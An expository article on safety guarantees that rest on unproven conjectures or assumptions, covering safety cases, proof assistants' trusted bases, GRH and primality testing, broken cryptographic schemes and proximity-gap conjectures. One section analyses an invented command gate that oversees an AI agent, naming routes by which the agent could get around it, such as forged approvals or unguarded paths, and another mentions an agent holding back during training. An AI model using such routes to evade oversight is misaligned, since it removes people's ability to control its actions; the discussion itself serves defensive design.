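# Safety guarantees that rest on unproven conjectures or unverified assumptions

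## Safety cases, proofs and the conditions they carry

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The people who build or run a hazardous system write the safety case, and someone else, often a regulator, decides whether to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965, and lists car making, healthcare and high-rise building safety among the fields that now use it.

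*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure on the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance site ASEMS, requires a project to document that every identified risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The safety case does not have to show zero risk, and its evidence may combine test results, operating history, analysis and judgement. It holds only for a given application in a given environment, so an operator who puts the same machine to a new use has to make a new case.

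*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a common layout to AI, dividing a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this controller never opens both valves at once". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a log of ten thousand test runs. The argument is the rule that gets from the evidence to the claim, and it is often the weak part. In this example, it must justify inferring what happens on the next run from the previous ten thousand. Formal methods, roughly mathematical proofs about a system, are one of the seven families of evidence that the paper distinguishes.

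Safety cases for the most capable AI systems are still mostly at the planning stage. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the UK's AI Security Institute that nobody yet knew how to argue robustly that such systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases were out of reach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, but still treated full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

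### What a proof adds

A proof can cover every input of a described kind, including those that nobody thought to test. The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, gives an example from lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any string of bytes shorter than a gigabyte returns the original, which testing could not establish because there are too many such strings to try.

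Feakins and colleagues argue that too many AI safety cases rest on the developer having tested the finished system and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. A proof is closer to the engine example because it is evidence about how a system is built.

A formal proof is written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software that people or AI systems use to write and check such proofs. The final check is done by the kernel, a small part of the program that contains little besides the rules of logic. If the kernel is correct, it rejects faulty steps even when the code around it has mistakes. *Trusting Computations* (2012), an account of one verified numerical program, points out that the kernel is usually far smaller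 than the proofs it checks, and so easier for people to check.

Engineers can use a solver to prove a safety property without writing the proof themselves. A solver is a program that automatically determines whether any values satisfy all of a set of logical constraints. (SAT solvers handle pure logic; SMT solvers add arithmetic and data types.) To prove that a controller never opens both valves, engineers translate the opposite claim, "the controller opens both valves", into constraints and run the solver on them. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no run of the controller opens both valves.

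A proof assistant or solver is sound if it never approves a false statement. A sound tool may still fail to prove a true statement, which is a nuisance, but an unsound tool is dangerous because its output can look just like a real proof.

Soundness is only one item in what proof engineers call the trusted base, which is all the software, hardware and axioms that must be right for a checked proof to establish its claim. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, credits the idea to Rushby, who proposed in 1981 that the security of a whole computer system may depend on the security of some part of it. A trusted part can still have flaws. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a computer-assisted result about the smallest networks that sort 11 and 12 numbers, includes Isabelle's proof checking in its trusted base without assuming that the base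 is free of bugs. The program that did the large search is outside the base because it produced a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate, verified program could check.

Proofs about a working system rest on many assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume* is the developers' list for seL4, a microkernel (the innermost layer of an operating system). The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the machine in a good state, that the hardware behaves as the developers' model predicts, and that no attached device overwrites the microkernel's memory. They also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked the proof correctly, but the developers advise anyone who is worried to focus on the first group instead.

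That judgement comes from people who are proud of their proof, but lean-zip's history fits it. The blogger at kirancodes.me had an AI agent test the program on more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory error in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the support software beneath every running Lean program. The proof had assumed that the runtime was correct. In fact, a very large size request made the machine set aside a tiny block of memory and then write past the end of it.

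### The form of a conditional guarantee

A conditional guarantee is a proved statement of the form "if these conditions hold, the system has this property". A condition is anything the guarantee needs to be true and does not itself prove. With three conditions and a safety property S, the guarantee reads:

(A1 and A2 and A3) implies S

To get from this line to S, somebody has to establish A1, A2 and A3 separately. S then follows by modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

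If A1 is false, the theorem is still true, because "if A then B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false. But the theorem then gives no reason to believe either that S holds or that it fails. The system may be unsafe despite the valid proof, or S may hold by luck or for some unrelated reason. *Trusting Computations* gives a simple example of using an implication without establishing its condition: someone who deduces B from "A" and "if C then B" may have reached a true result, but the proof is wrong.

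Comparator is a tool for checking Lean proofs from untrusted sources. Its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists the conditions its guarantee depends on before it lists the guarantee itself. One condition is that the Lean kernel is correct. If the user switches on a second, independent kernel, only one of the two has to be correct, and this weaker condition makes the guarantee stronger. At the limit, a condition can be discharged, meaning proved or checked, so that the guarantee no longer depends on it.

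Safety arguments about AI can have the same structure, with much less precise conditions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI research agent that its developers train through debates between two AI systems, with a human as judge. Their conclusion requires, among other things, that the agent did not hold back good moves during training and that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. They list these conditions and say that nobody can yet use them to make a strong argument.

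### Conjectures, tools and idealised numbers

Calling all of these things "assumptions" hides how differently they fail.

Some guarantees rest on a conjecture, a precise mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted. Cryptographers mostly work with hardness assumptions, which are conjectures that no feasible algorithm solves a given problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Whether a conjecture is true does not change over time or depend on how carefully a system is built, though what people know about it can change. A refutation would invalidate the guarantee of every system that relies on the conjecture, and those guarantees would have been unfounded from the day each system went into service. With a hardness assumption, however, the practical danger starts only when someone finds a fast algorithm and can run it.

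A bug in a solver or proof assistant matters to a proof only if checking that proof triggers it. In July 2026 Lean's developers repaired a kernel flaw that could make Lean accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Patrick Hulin had discovered it with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the flaw only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so it was unlikely to affect an ordinary proof written in good faith. Unlike a result that rests on a conjecture, an old proof can also be rechecked with the repaired tool, and if it passes, this bug is no longer a reason to doubt it. AI-generated proofs call for more caution. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed ones in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead.

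Many proofs about numerical programs, including neural networks, assume that the computer calculates exactly with real numbers. This assumption is false. Actual machines mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, call these the most common way of approximating real numbers. *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, in the manual for the programming language Python, explains that hardware stores these numbers as binary fractions. It can store 0.625 exactly, as 1/2 + 1/8, but not most decimal fractions, just as 1/3 has no exact finite decimal form. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004.

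Computer calculations are not exact, so a proof that relies on them needs a bound on the error and a margin larger than that bound. Rounding will not affect the conclusion if the proof places a result far above the required threshold, but it may invalidate the conclusion if the result is only slightly above it.

Every guarantee also depends on the specification and the model of the world being right. Formal proofs, as the developers of seL4 warn, "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a branch of cryptography, counts the theorem statement as part of the trusted base, because a kernel will accept a misstated theorem that establishes nothing. Translation can also introduce errors. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes how a mistake in converting a program for the solver could produce a query that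 the solver correctly proves even though the property the programmer wrote is false. lean-zip had a second bug, a crash in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had stated a theorem.

### A gate for an AI agent

An invented example combines the conditions in one guarantee. A company lets an AI agent run its computer systems, but the agent cannot act on them directly. It sends each command to a gate, a small program that carries out the command or refuses it. The gate makes two checks on high-impact commands (deleting backups, changing access rights, moving money).

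The gate checks for a human approval. The approver signs the exact command with a secret key, and the gate verifies the digital signature with the matching public key. Anyone can verify a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can easily make one. The signature scheme has a proof that any feasible way to forge signatures would yield a feasible way to solve a certain mathematical problem. The approval therefore depends on a hardness assumption, the belief among cryptographers that this problem can't feasibly be solved.

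The gate also uses a neural network to flag anomalies. The company keeps a catalogue of known attacks, each described as a list of numbers, and wants the network to flag slight variations on them too. Its engineers have a robustness proof that the network flags every input within a fixed distance of each attack in the catalogue. The proof assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact.

As for the gate program, the engineers asked a solver for any situation in which it carries out a high-impact command although the signature check failed or the network raised a flag. The solver answered "unsatisfiable". The property and its conditions are these:

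- S: the gate never carries out a high-impact command that no approver signed, and never carries out one that lies within the fixed distance of a catalogued attack.
- A1 (signature): no feasible algorithm solves the problem on which the signature scheme rests.
- A2 (solver): every "unsatisfiable" on which the gate's proof relies was correct.
- A3 (numerics): on every input that the robustness proof covers, the deployed network, with all its rounding, reaches the same verdict as the ideal network with exact arithmetic.

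(Strictly, a forger could also guess a valid signature by luck. The chance is so small that the example ignores it.)

A2 is deliberately much narrower than "the solver has no bugs". The solver could have hundreds of bugs, and A2 would still be true if none of them affected these answers. The robustness proof assumes that the machine calculates with real numbers. That is plainly false, so a guarantee that depended on it would not support the second half of S. A3 therefore replaces it with a weaker assumption that could be true.

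A1 and A3 are hypotheses of the theorem, while A2 concerns whether the engineers have a theorem at all. What they know is that A2 implies ((A1 and A3) implies S). This is logically equivalent to (A1 and A2 and A3) implies S, so the three can be listed together.

The assumptions do not support S equally, though. If A1 fails, only the first half of S loses its support, because the agent or an accomplice might forge an approval. If A3 fails, only the second half does. If A2 fails, both halves do, because neither check is useful unless the gate acts on its result.

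The formula leaves out the ordinary conditions. The approver must read what they sign and keep the key secret. The agent must have no route around the gate, the list of high-impact commands must be complete, and the attacks in the catalogue must resemble those that occur. A company that listed only A1, A2 and A3 in its safety case would probably omit the most likely ways for the gate to fail.

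## Theorems that assume an open conjecture

The approver in the gate example needs a secret key to sign commands. To generate one for RSA, a widely used signature scheme, a program draws large random numbers until it has two primes, then multiplies them. A 4,096-bit key comes from two 2,048-bit primes, so the program must tell primes of that size from composites (numbers with smaller factors). If it mistakes a composite for a prime, signatures may fail and the key may be easier to break than its length suggests. Trying every possible divisor would take far too long. Between 1976 and 2002, mathematicians knew only one kind of test that was fast, used no randomness and was always right, and the proof that it worked assumed an open conjecture.

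### Miller's test

*Riemann's Hypothesis and Tests for Primality* (Miller, 1976) introduced the test. In its modern form, the program writes an odd number n as 2^t × u + 1, with u odd. It picks a base a that is not divisible by n, computes a^u modulo n, and squares the result t times, reducing modulo n each time. If n is prime, the last number must be 1, by Fermat's little theorem. Also, the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1. So for a prime n, the sequence either starts at 1 or reaches −1 before it reaches 1. If neither happens, n is composite, and a is called a witness.

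For n = 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, n − 1 = 2^4 × 35, and base 2 gives the sequence 263, 166, 67, 1, 1. The last number is 1, so Fermat's theorem alone would not show that 561 is composite. But the first 1 comes from squaring 67, which is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 561, so 2 is a witness. 67 can square to 1 without being 1 or −1 because it leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 and by 11, but −1 on division by 17.

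The test never rejects a prime. It errs only when it tries too few bases to find a witness for a composite number, so its correctness depends on how large the smallest witness can be.

*Miller's primality test* (1979) simplifies the original argument and uses the Jacobi symbol (a|d), which is 1, −1 or 0 depending on the remainder when a is divided by d. Suppose n is composite and not a power of a prime (prime powers are easy to check separately). Then there is a d, either a prime factor of n or a product of two of them, such that testing n with any a for which (a|d) = −1 shows that n is composite. About half of all primes a have this property. The proof uses the conjecture to rule out an unlucky d for which the symbol stays at 1 for a very long initial run of primes.

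The generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) limits such runs. *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) gives the definitions. The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., extended to complex numbers s. The Riemann hypothesis states that all its zeros with real part between 0 and 1 have real part exactly 1/2. A Dirichlet L-function replaces the numerators with a repeating pattern of values, such as those of a Jacobi symbol, and GRH is the same statement for every such function. The zeros control how unevenly the pattern's values can be distributed over the primes. A very long run of 1s would require a zero with real part between 1/2 and 1, which GRH rules out.

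Eric Bach made the limit explicit in a dissertation published in 1985. Under GRH, every odd composite n has a witness below 2(ln n)² (PrimePages, *Miller's test*). For a 2,048-bit number, ln n is about 1,420, so the limit is about 4 million. Miller pointed out that only prime bases matter, which leaves about 285,000. Testing that many is feasible, but slow for a program that has to try many candidates before it finds a prime.

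### Doing without the conjecture

Key generators normally choose bases at random instead. This variant is the Miller–Rabin test. *On a Modification of the Agrawal-Biswas Primality Test* (2018) gives the standard bound that one random base fails to detect an odd composite with probability at most 1/4. With 64 independent bases, this probability is at most 4^-64, or about 3 in 10^39. The bound doesn't depend on a conjecture, and testing 64 bases takes less than 1/4,000 of the work of using all 285,000 primes as bases.

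It does need random bases. *Testing for primes less than a quintillion* (Cook, 2019) gives the example of 3,825,123,056,546,413,051, a product of three primes that passes the test for all nine prime bases from 2 to 23. A program that used only those nine bases would always accept it as prime. Jiang and Deng proved that no smaller composite passes all nine, so below that number the nine bases determine whether a number is prime without relying on a conjecture or on chance.

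In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena introduced the AKS test, which needs neither the conjecture nor a size limit. *Primes in P*, a university lecture, describes it as the first test to be unconditional, exact and polynomial-time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the number of digits. That power is about 4 for Miller's test and about 6 for the best analysed variants of AKS. At 2,048 bits, AKS therefore takes millions of times more work, ignoring constant factors, and hardly anyone uses it to generate keys.

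Miller's paper also contained an unconditional test. It took about n^(1/7) steps to test a number n, or about 2^293 for a 2,048-bit number, so it was useless at that size.

A result that depends on a conjecture often has an unconditional substitute that is weaker in some way, with a small chance of error, a longer running time or a narrower range. The author of a safety case should look for one before estimating how likely the conjecture is to be true. For a key generator, an error probability of 4^-64 is so far below the chance of a hardware fault that Miller's stronger guarantee adds almost nothing.

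### The proof of GRH

The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis and GRH for Dirichlet L-functions, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*), and several people have since rechecked it independently. In August, Scientific American had still judged the Riemann hypothesis no closer to being solved, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

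The proof made Miller's test unconditional, because the 1979 paper assumes GRH only for L-functions built from Jacobi symbols, which are Dirichlet L-functions. It also made unconditional Miller's theorem that a fast way to compute Euler's φ function (how many numbers up to n share no factor with n) would give a fast way to factor n. This matters for RSA, because anyone who knows φ of the public number can work out the secret key. The proof didn't change how any program behaved, but it changed what people could justifiably say about programs that had been running for decades.

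For now, anyone who uses GRH as a theorem relies on Lean's trusted base instead of a conjecture. That is an improvement, but a safety case should record the new dependence. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, called the proof "enormous" and expected it to take some time to digest. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still left thirteen steps as hypotheses. On the same day, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a proposed proof of GRH by Alessandro Masullo, made without AI, and asked people to check it. A second proof could reduce the dependence on Lean.

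### What the proof left open

Miller wrote that he was assuming the "Extended Riemann Hypothesis". Today that name usually means a broader conjecture about the zeta functions of number fields. A number field is the rational numbers enlarged by a root of a polynomial. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, places this conjecture one level above GRH and reports that it is still open in general. A reader who thought Miller meant this broader conjecture would wrongly conclude that his test is still conditional.

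The broader conjecture matters when computing class groups. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but the integers of a number field may not. If we allow √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorization fails. To compute it, a program lists prime ideals (objects that replace primes and restore unique factorization) up to some size, then works out the relations between them. If the list stops too early, the program may report a group that is too small.

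Elsenhans and Voight (2025), in *Computing class groups and unit groups in Magma*, show how much the conjecture lowers the bound they need. Without it, they use Minkowski's bound, which grows with the square root of the discriminant d, a number that measures the field's complexity. If they assume the conjecture, Bach's bound of 12(ln |d|)² is enough. In one of their examples, a field of degree 13, Minkowski's bound is 2.6 × 10^39, which they call practically useless, while Bach's is about 500,000. Grenié and Molteni (2016), in *Explicit bounds for generators of the class group*, lowered Bach's constant from 12 to 4.01, which reduces the bound in this example to about 165,000.

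These bounds assume the hypothesis for L-functions attached to the class group, and for most fields those are not Dirichlet L-functions, so the November 20 proof does not cover them. Nine days later, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method to fields whose defining polynomial has only real roots, including the L-functions these bounds require. The degree-13 example is such a field, so its bound of 500,000 no longer depends on a conjecture. The bounds for most other fields still do, including nearly all those that add the square root of a negative number. Lean checked Axiom Math's deduction from three published theorems, but not the theorems themselves.

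There is a weaker, unconditional substitute here too, but such a substitute can be useless at the size someone needs. In October, Thorner (2026) proved in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* that no number field's zeta function has a zero with real part above 1 − 1/6000. Later work widened the zero-free region, and Cook mentions a paper that extends it to about 1 − 1/8. A region of width ε gives a bound of roughly (ln |d|)^(1/ε) for the class group, where d is the discriminant. At a discriminant like that of the degree-13 example, a width of 1/8 gives a bound of about 3 × 10^18, which is far below Minkowski's bound but still too large to use. A width of 1/32 gives a bound larger than Minkowski's.

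For a single field, a user can often remove the condition by computation. *General number fields*, the manual of the widely used number-theory program PARI/GP, warns that the class groups the program computes may be wrong if GRH is false. The program has a command that certifies a result unconditionally, but it takes exponential time. The manual recommends working with provisional results and then certifying only what the final answer needs.

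Software bugs have been a more immediate problem than the conjecture. Elsenhans and Voight found that a bug in Magma, another such program, had long disabled a step needed for its unconditional results. They thought it quite unlikely that the bug had ever made Magma return a wrong class group, but Magma had not proved the results of users who avoided assuming GRH to be certain.

### A conjecture that was false

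The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was disproved in the same month. It concerns polyhedra, which are regions bounded by flat faces in any number of dimensions. In linear programming, the plans that satisfy a list of linear constraints form such a region, and the task is to find the best plan. The simplex method, a standard way of doing this, starts at one corner and moves along edges to the best corner. The conjecture held that any two corners are connected by a path whose number of edges is bounded by a polynomial in the number of constraints and dimensions.

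On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Lean accepted. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimization. The disproof implies that no rule for choosing the next edge can keep the simplex method's walk short on every problem from every starting corner, because sometimes no short walk exists. If the conjecture had been true, such a rule would have remained possible, but the conjecture would not have provided one.

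The disproof did not set linear programming back. OpenAI's other result that day was an algorithm that solves linear programs in a polynomial number of arithmetic steps, regardless of how many digits the numbers have. There was also an older unconditional bound, which the disproof does not affect. In 1992 Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman proved that n constraints in d dimensions never require more than n^(log₂ d + 2) edges, though this bound grows faster than any polynomial.

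It would have been hard to tell in advance which of the two conjectures would survive. The Riemann hypothesis had much more evidence behind it, since computers had checked trillions of zeros and found every one on the line, but such evidence can mislead. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* gives the example of a standard estimate of how many primes lie below x. The estimate is never below the true count for any x up to 10^19, yet mathematicians have proved that it falls below the true count near 1.4 × 10^316.

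### Why hardness is a different kind of claim

Unlike GRH and the Hirsch conjecture, which are about numbers and shapes, a hardness assumption is about what algorithms can do and, in practice, what people know how to do. This makes the assumption difficult to state for a single RSA key. A very short program can break the key by printing its two prime factors. That program exists even if nobody can write it down, so "no fast program breaks this key" is false. Cryptographers therefore state the assumption for random keys of increasing length. But the company with the gate has a single key of fixed length, which is safe only as long as no attacker has the factors or a practical way of finding them.

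A proof of GRH would not by itself help attackers, because they can already run any algorithm whose analysis assumes GRH, and they don't need to know why it works.

Cryptography depends on P ≠ NP, which is still an open conjecture, but a proof of it would not be enough to show that cryptography is secure. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of those for which some algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Breaking a key amounts to finding a secret that is easy to check, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time attack exists on essentially every public-key scheme.

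P ≠ NP would mean that every algorithm for the hardest problems in NP is slow on some inputs. An algorithm could still be fast on 99.9% of inputs, and since a key generator picks keys at random, nearly all keys would then be weak. No one knows whether factoring is among the hardest problems in NP, so it could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

P ≠ NP is also about growth rates. Suppose the best attack on an n-bit key takes 2^(n/100) steps. This is exponential, so it eventually overtakes every polynomial as keys get longer, but at 2,048 bits it is only about 1.5 million steps, which a laptop performs in a moment. An attack that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but impractical. To say that a particular key is safe, cryptographers have to estimate how many steps the best attack they know would take at that exact size, and then hope that nobody finds a much better one.

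### SIKE and HAWK

That hope failed completely for SIKE, a scheme that lets two computers agree on a secret key and was designed to withstand quantum computers. Its security rested on the difficulty of finding certain maps, called isogenies, between elliptic curves. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying method in 2011, and for eleven years the best known attacks took exponential time. On 5 July 2022 the US standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant cryptography.

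Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, recovered a secret key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack also broke the highest level in less than a day, so longer keys did not solve the problem. Within two months the SIKE team acknowledged that the scheme was insecure and that nobody should use it.

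SIKE's users had to publish extra information, the images of certain points under their secret map, and Castryck and Decru exploited it with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Christophe Petit had already used the same information in 2017 to break some modified versions of the scheme. Experts had reason to trust that isogenies are hard to find in general, and the attack did not show otherwise, but SIKE depended on a more specific problem that was much easier.

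The attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, was less severe. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic on 28 July 2026, describes an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and nobody had deployed it. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication.

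People trust a hardness assumption mainly because attempts to break it have failed, so the strength of "two years of review" as evidence depends on how much searching was done in that time. If a model can find in 60 hours what the reviewers missed, then a record from before such models existed is weaker evidence than it used to be. New schemes can make up for this by undergoing the same kind of search before anyone adopts them.

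### What breaks when a conjecture falls

If GRH turned out to be false, Miller's test would lose its proof but might still give correct answers. A zero off the critical line would not by itself produce a composite that passes the test, and the randomized version would be unaffected. A team whose safety guarantee loses its proof in this way can keep the system running while it replaces the proof.

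With SIKE the property itself failed, so no new argument could restore the guarantee. When an encryption scheme breaks, an attacker can also read any old traffic they recorded. Signatures are less exposed in this way. If the gate's signature scheme broke tomorrow, an attacker could forge new approvals but could not undo the gate's past refusals. Combining two schemes also helps. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they paired it with an ordinary elliptic-curve key exchange, so an eavesdropper had to break both. The guarantee then needed only one of the two assumptions to be true, as with the second kernel in Comparator.

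HAWK lost some of its security margin. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, where k bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^k steps, so halving the bits reduces the attacker's work to its square root. A key with 256 bits of strength would still have 128, which is far beyond any attacker. But a key that started with 128 would be left with 64, and a well-funded organization can perform 2^64 steps. Whether a user kept the guarantee after such a discovery would therefore depend on how long a key they had chosen beforehand.

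## Proof systems that relied on the proximity-gap conjectures

In November 2025, mathematicians refuted a conjecture that was part of the security argument for systems already in use that produce succinct proofs of computation. In these systems, someone with a powerful computer runs a program and attaches a short proof that the program gives the stated output. Anyone can check the proof in far less time than it would take to rerun the program.

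The blockchain Ethereum is the main user of these proof systems. Each node that checks a new block currently re-executes all of its transactions. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkEVM Security Overview* (2026) describes a plan in which specialised provers would execute the block and the other nodes would check only a proof. Rollups, networks that process transactions elsewhere and report the results to Ethereum, already depend on such proofs. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, written for the Foundation, Kadianakis (2025) pointed out that an attacker who can forge a proof can create tokens from nothing or steal funds.

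### How a few samples catch a cheat

The prover starts with a table that records every step of the computation. A cheating prover may need only one false entry among millions, so a verifier that checked a few random entries would almost certainly miss it. The prover therefore has to encode the table so that any error spreads widely.

Reed–Solomon codes do this using arithmetic in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime q. The prover finds the polynomial of degree below k that passes through the k numbers in the table, then writes out its values at n points, where n is larger than k. A list of n values produced this way is a codeword, and any list of n values is a word. The rate ρ is k/n, so at ρ = 1/2 the encoding is twice as long as the data. Two different polynomials of degree below k agree at fewer than k points, so at ρ = 1/2 changing a single entry in the table changes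 more than half of the codeword.

This only helps if the prover sent a codeword or something close to one, which the verifier checks with a proximity test. A word's distance from the code is the smallest share of its positions that must change to make it a codeword. In FRI, a widely used proximity test, the prover first commits to the word with a hash function, which prevents later changes. The prover then splits the word into two words of half the length, u and v. The verifier picks a random number z, and the prover commits to u + zv. If the original was a codeword, this combination is a codeword of a shorter code. After 20 of these foldings, a word with a million entries has shrunk to a single entry. Finally, the verifier opens random positions to check that the prover folded them correctly.

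A word at distance δ from the code passes one of these queries with probability at most 1 − δ. In practice the verifier's random choices come from a hash of the prover's messages, so a cheating prover can privately try different messages until the choices are favourable. With s queries, this takes about (1/(1 − δ))^s attempts, or s × log₂(1/(1 − δ)) bits of security.

The designers choose the δ beyond which the test has to reject. A larger δ makes each query worth more, so the proof needs fewer of them and is shorter. At ρ = 1/2, the three natural choices give:

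| Threshold | δ | Chance of passing one query | Bits from 100 queries | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-decoding radius, (1 − ρ)/2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | about 41 | 309 |
| Johnson bound, 1 − √ρ | 0.293 | 0.707 | 50 | 256 |
| Capacity, 1 − ρ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 128 |

Within the unique-decoding radius, a word has at most one codeword near it. Up to the Johnson bound it may have several, but provably only a few. Capacity is an absolute limit because any k points lie on some polynomial of degree below k. Every word therefore agrees with some codeword on at least a share ρ of its positions, and a cheating prover can always pass a query with probability ρ. Designers who set δ at capacity assumed that a cheating prover could hardly improve on that probability.

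These figures cover only the query phase. A cheating prover can also succeed if z or the other random choices happen to favor it, and extra queries don't make that less likely, so the whole proof is no more secure than its weakest phase.

### What the conjecture was for

The verifier wants to know about u and v but tests u + zv. If two words far from the code often had combinations close to it, errors could disappear in the folding. A proximity gap rules this out. Suppose u + zv is within δ of the code for more than a small number of values of z. Then u and v must themselves be close to codewords, and they must match those codewords on the same set of positions, which has to make up at least a share 1 − δ of the whole. (This stronger form is called correlated agreement.)

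Eli Ben-Sasson and four colleagues proved such results up to the Johnson bound and in 2020 conjectured that they hold up to capacity. The designers of later tests added related conjectures, and many companies chose parameters in the unproven range between the two bounds. A query at capacity provides exactly twice as much security as one at the Johnson bound for every rate ρ, because log(1/ρ) is twice log(1/√ρ).

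### The refutations

zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, an explainer by a security firm, lists six related papers that appeared within a single week. Three of them refuted the conjecture near capacity: one by Diamond and Gruen, one by Crites and Stewart, and one by a group that included Ben-Sasson and three of the others who had proposed it. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three conjectures, on which the security analyses of FRI and three newer tests, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR, relied.

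A counting argument shows why the conjecture fails. Take a random word and a code with 1,000 positions and rate 1/2, over a field of about 2^31 elements. Exactly one polynomial of the right degree passes through any 500 of the word's entries. The chance that it also matches 20 other given entries is about 2^-620. But there are about 2^993 ways to choose 520 positions out of 1,000, so a typical random word has a vast number of codewords within distance 0.48. For 40 additional matches, the chance falls to about 2^-1240 and there are about 2^990 ways to choose the positions, so a typical word has no codeword within distance 0.46.

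Suppose u is a word at distance 0.5 from the code, the maximum, and v is a random word. For every z except 0, u + zv is also a random word, so nearly all of these combinations lie within 0.48 of the code, although u does not. The proximity gap therefore fails at distance 0.48.

The same count shows that this argument does little damage. The failure begins about 1/log₂ q below capacity, which for this field means δ near 0.468. Lowering δ to that value reduces the security from 100 queries from 100 bits to 91, and 10% more queries recover the loss. In a field of 2^124 numbers, the increase is only about 2.4%. This fits zkSecurity's estimate that moving to the nearest parameters not yet refuted would lengthen proofs by up to 2–3%.

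In *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, Fenzi and Sanso (2025) described a more serious problem, a generic attack whose chance of success depends on how many codewords lie near the cheat's word. Many systems do most of their arithmetic in a small field, because processors handle it quickly, and draw only the random challenges from a much larger extension of it. Fenzi and Sanso showed that a small base field can make the number of nearby codewords very large, including at parameters in practical use. Roughly, each nearby codeword gives the cheat one more challenge value that would let a false proof through. With 2^40 nearby codewords and 2^124 possible challenges, the cheat would succeed about once in 2^84 attempts, no matter how many queries the verifier made.

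No practical attack followed. The counting arguments prove that nearby codewords exist, but a forger has to find a suitable one, and nobody has shown how to do this efficiently at the sizes in use. Under the conjecture, each attempt's chance of success was bounded even against a forger with unlimited computing power. At the refuted parameters, security now depends on the difficulty of finding suitable codewords, a hardness assumption that few people had studied for this purpose.

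The refutations did not affect the proofs up to the Johnson bound. Crites and Stewart also proposed minimally modified conjectures for the remaining range. However, they and Ben-Sasson's group showed that settling the question in that range would be at least as hard as solving an old open problem in list decoding, the task of finding every codeword near a given word.

### The prize questions in 2026

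The Ethereum Foundation is offering a $1 million Proximity Prize for determining how long the lists in list decoding can be and up to what distance proximity gaps hold. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) set out these grand challenges in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*.

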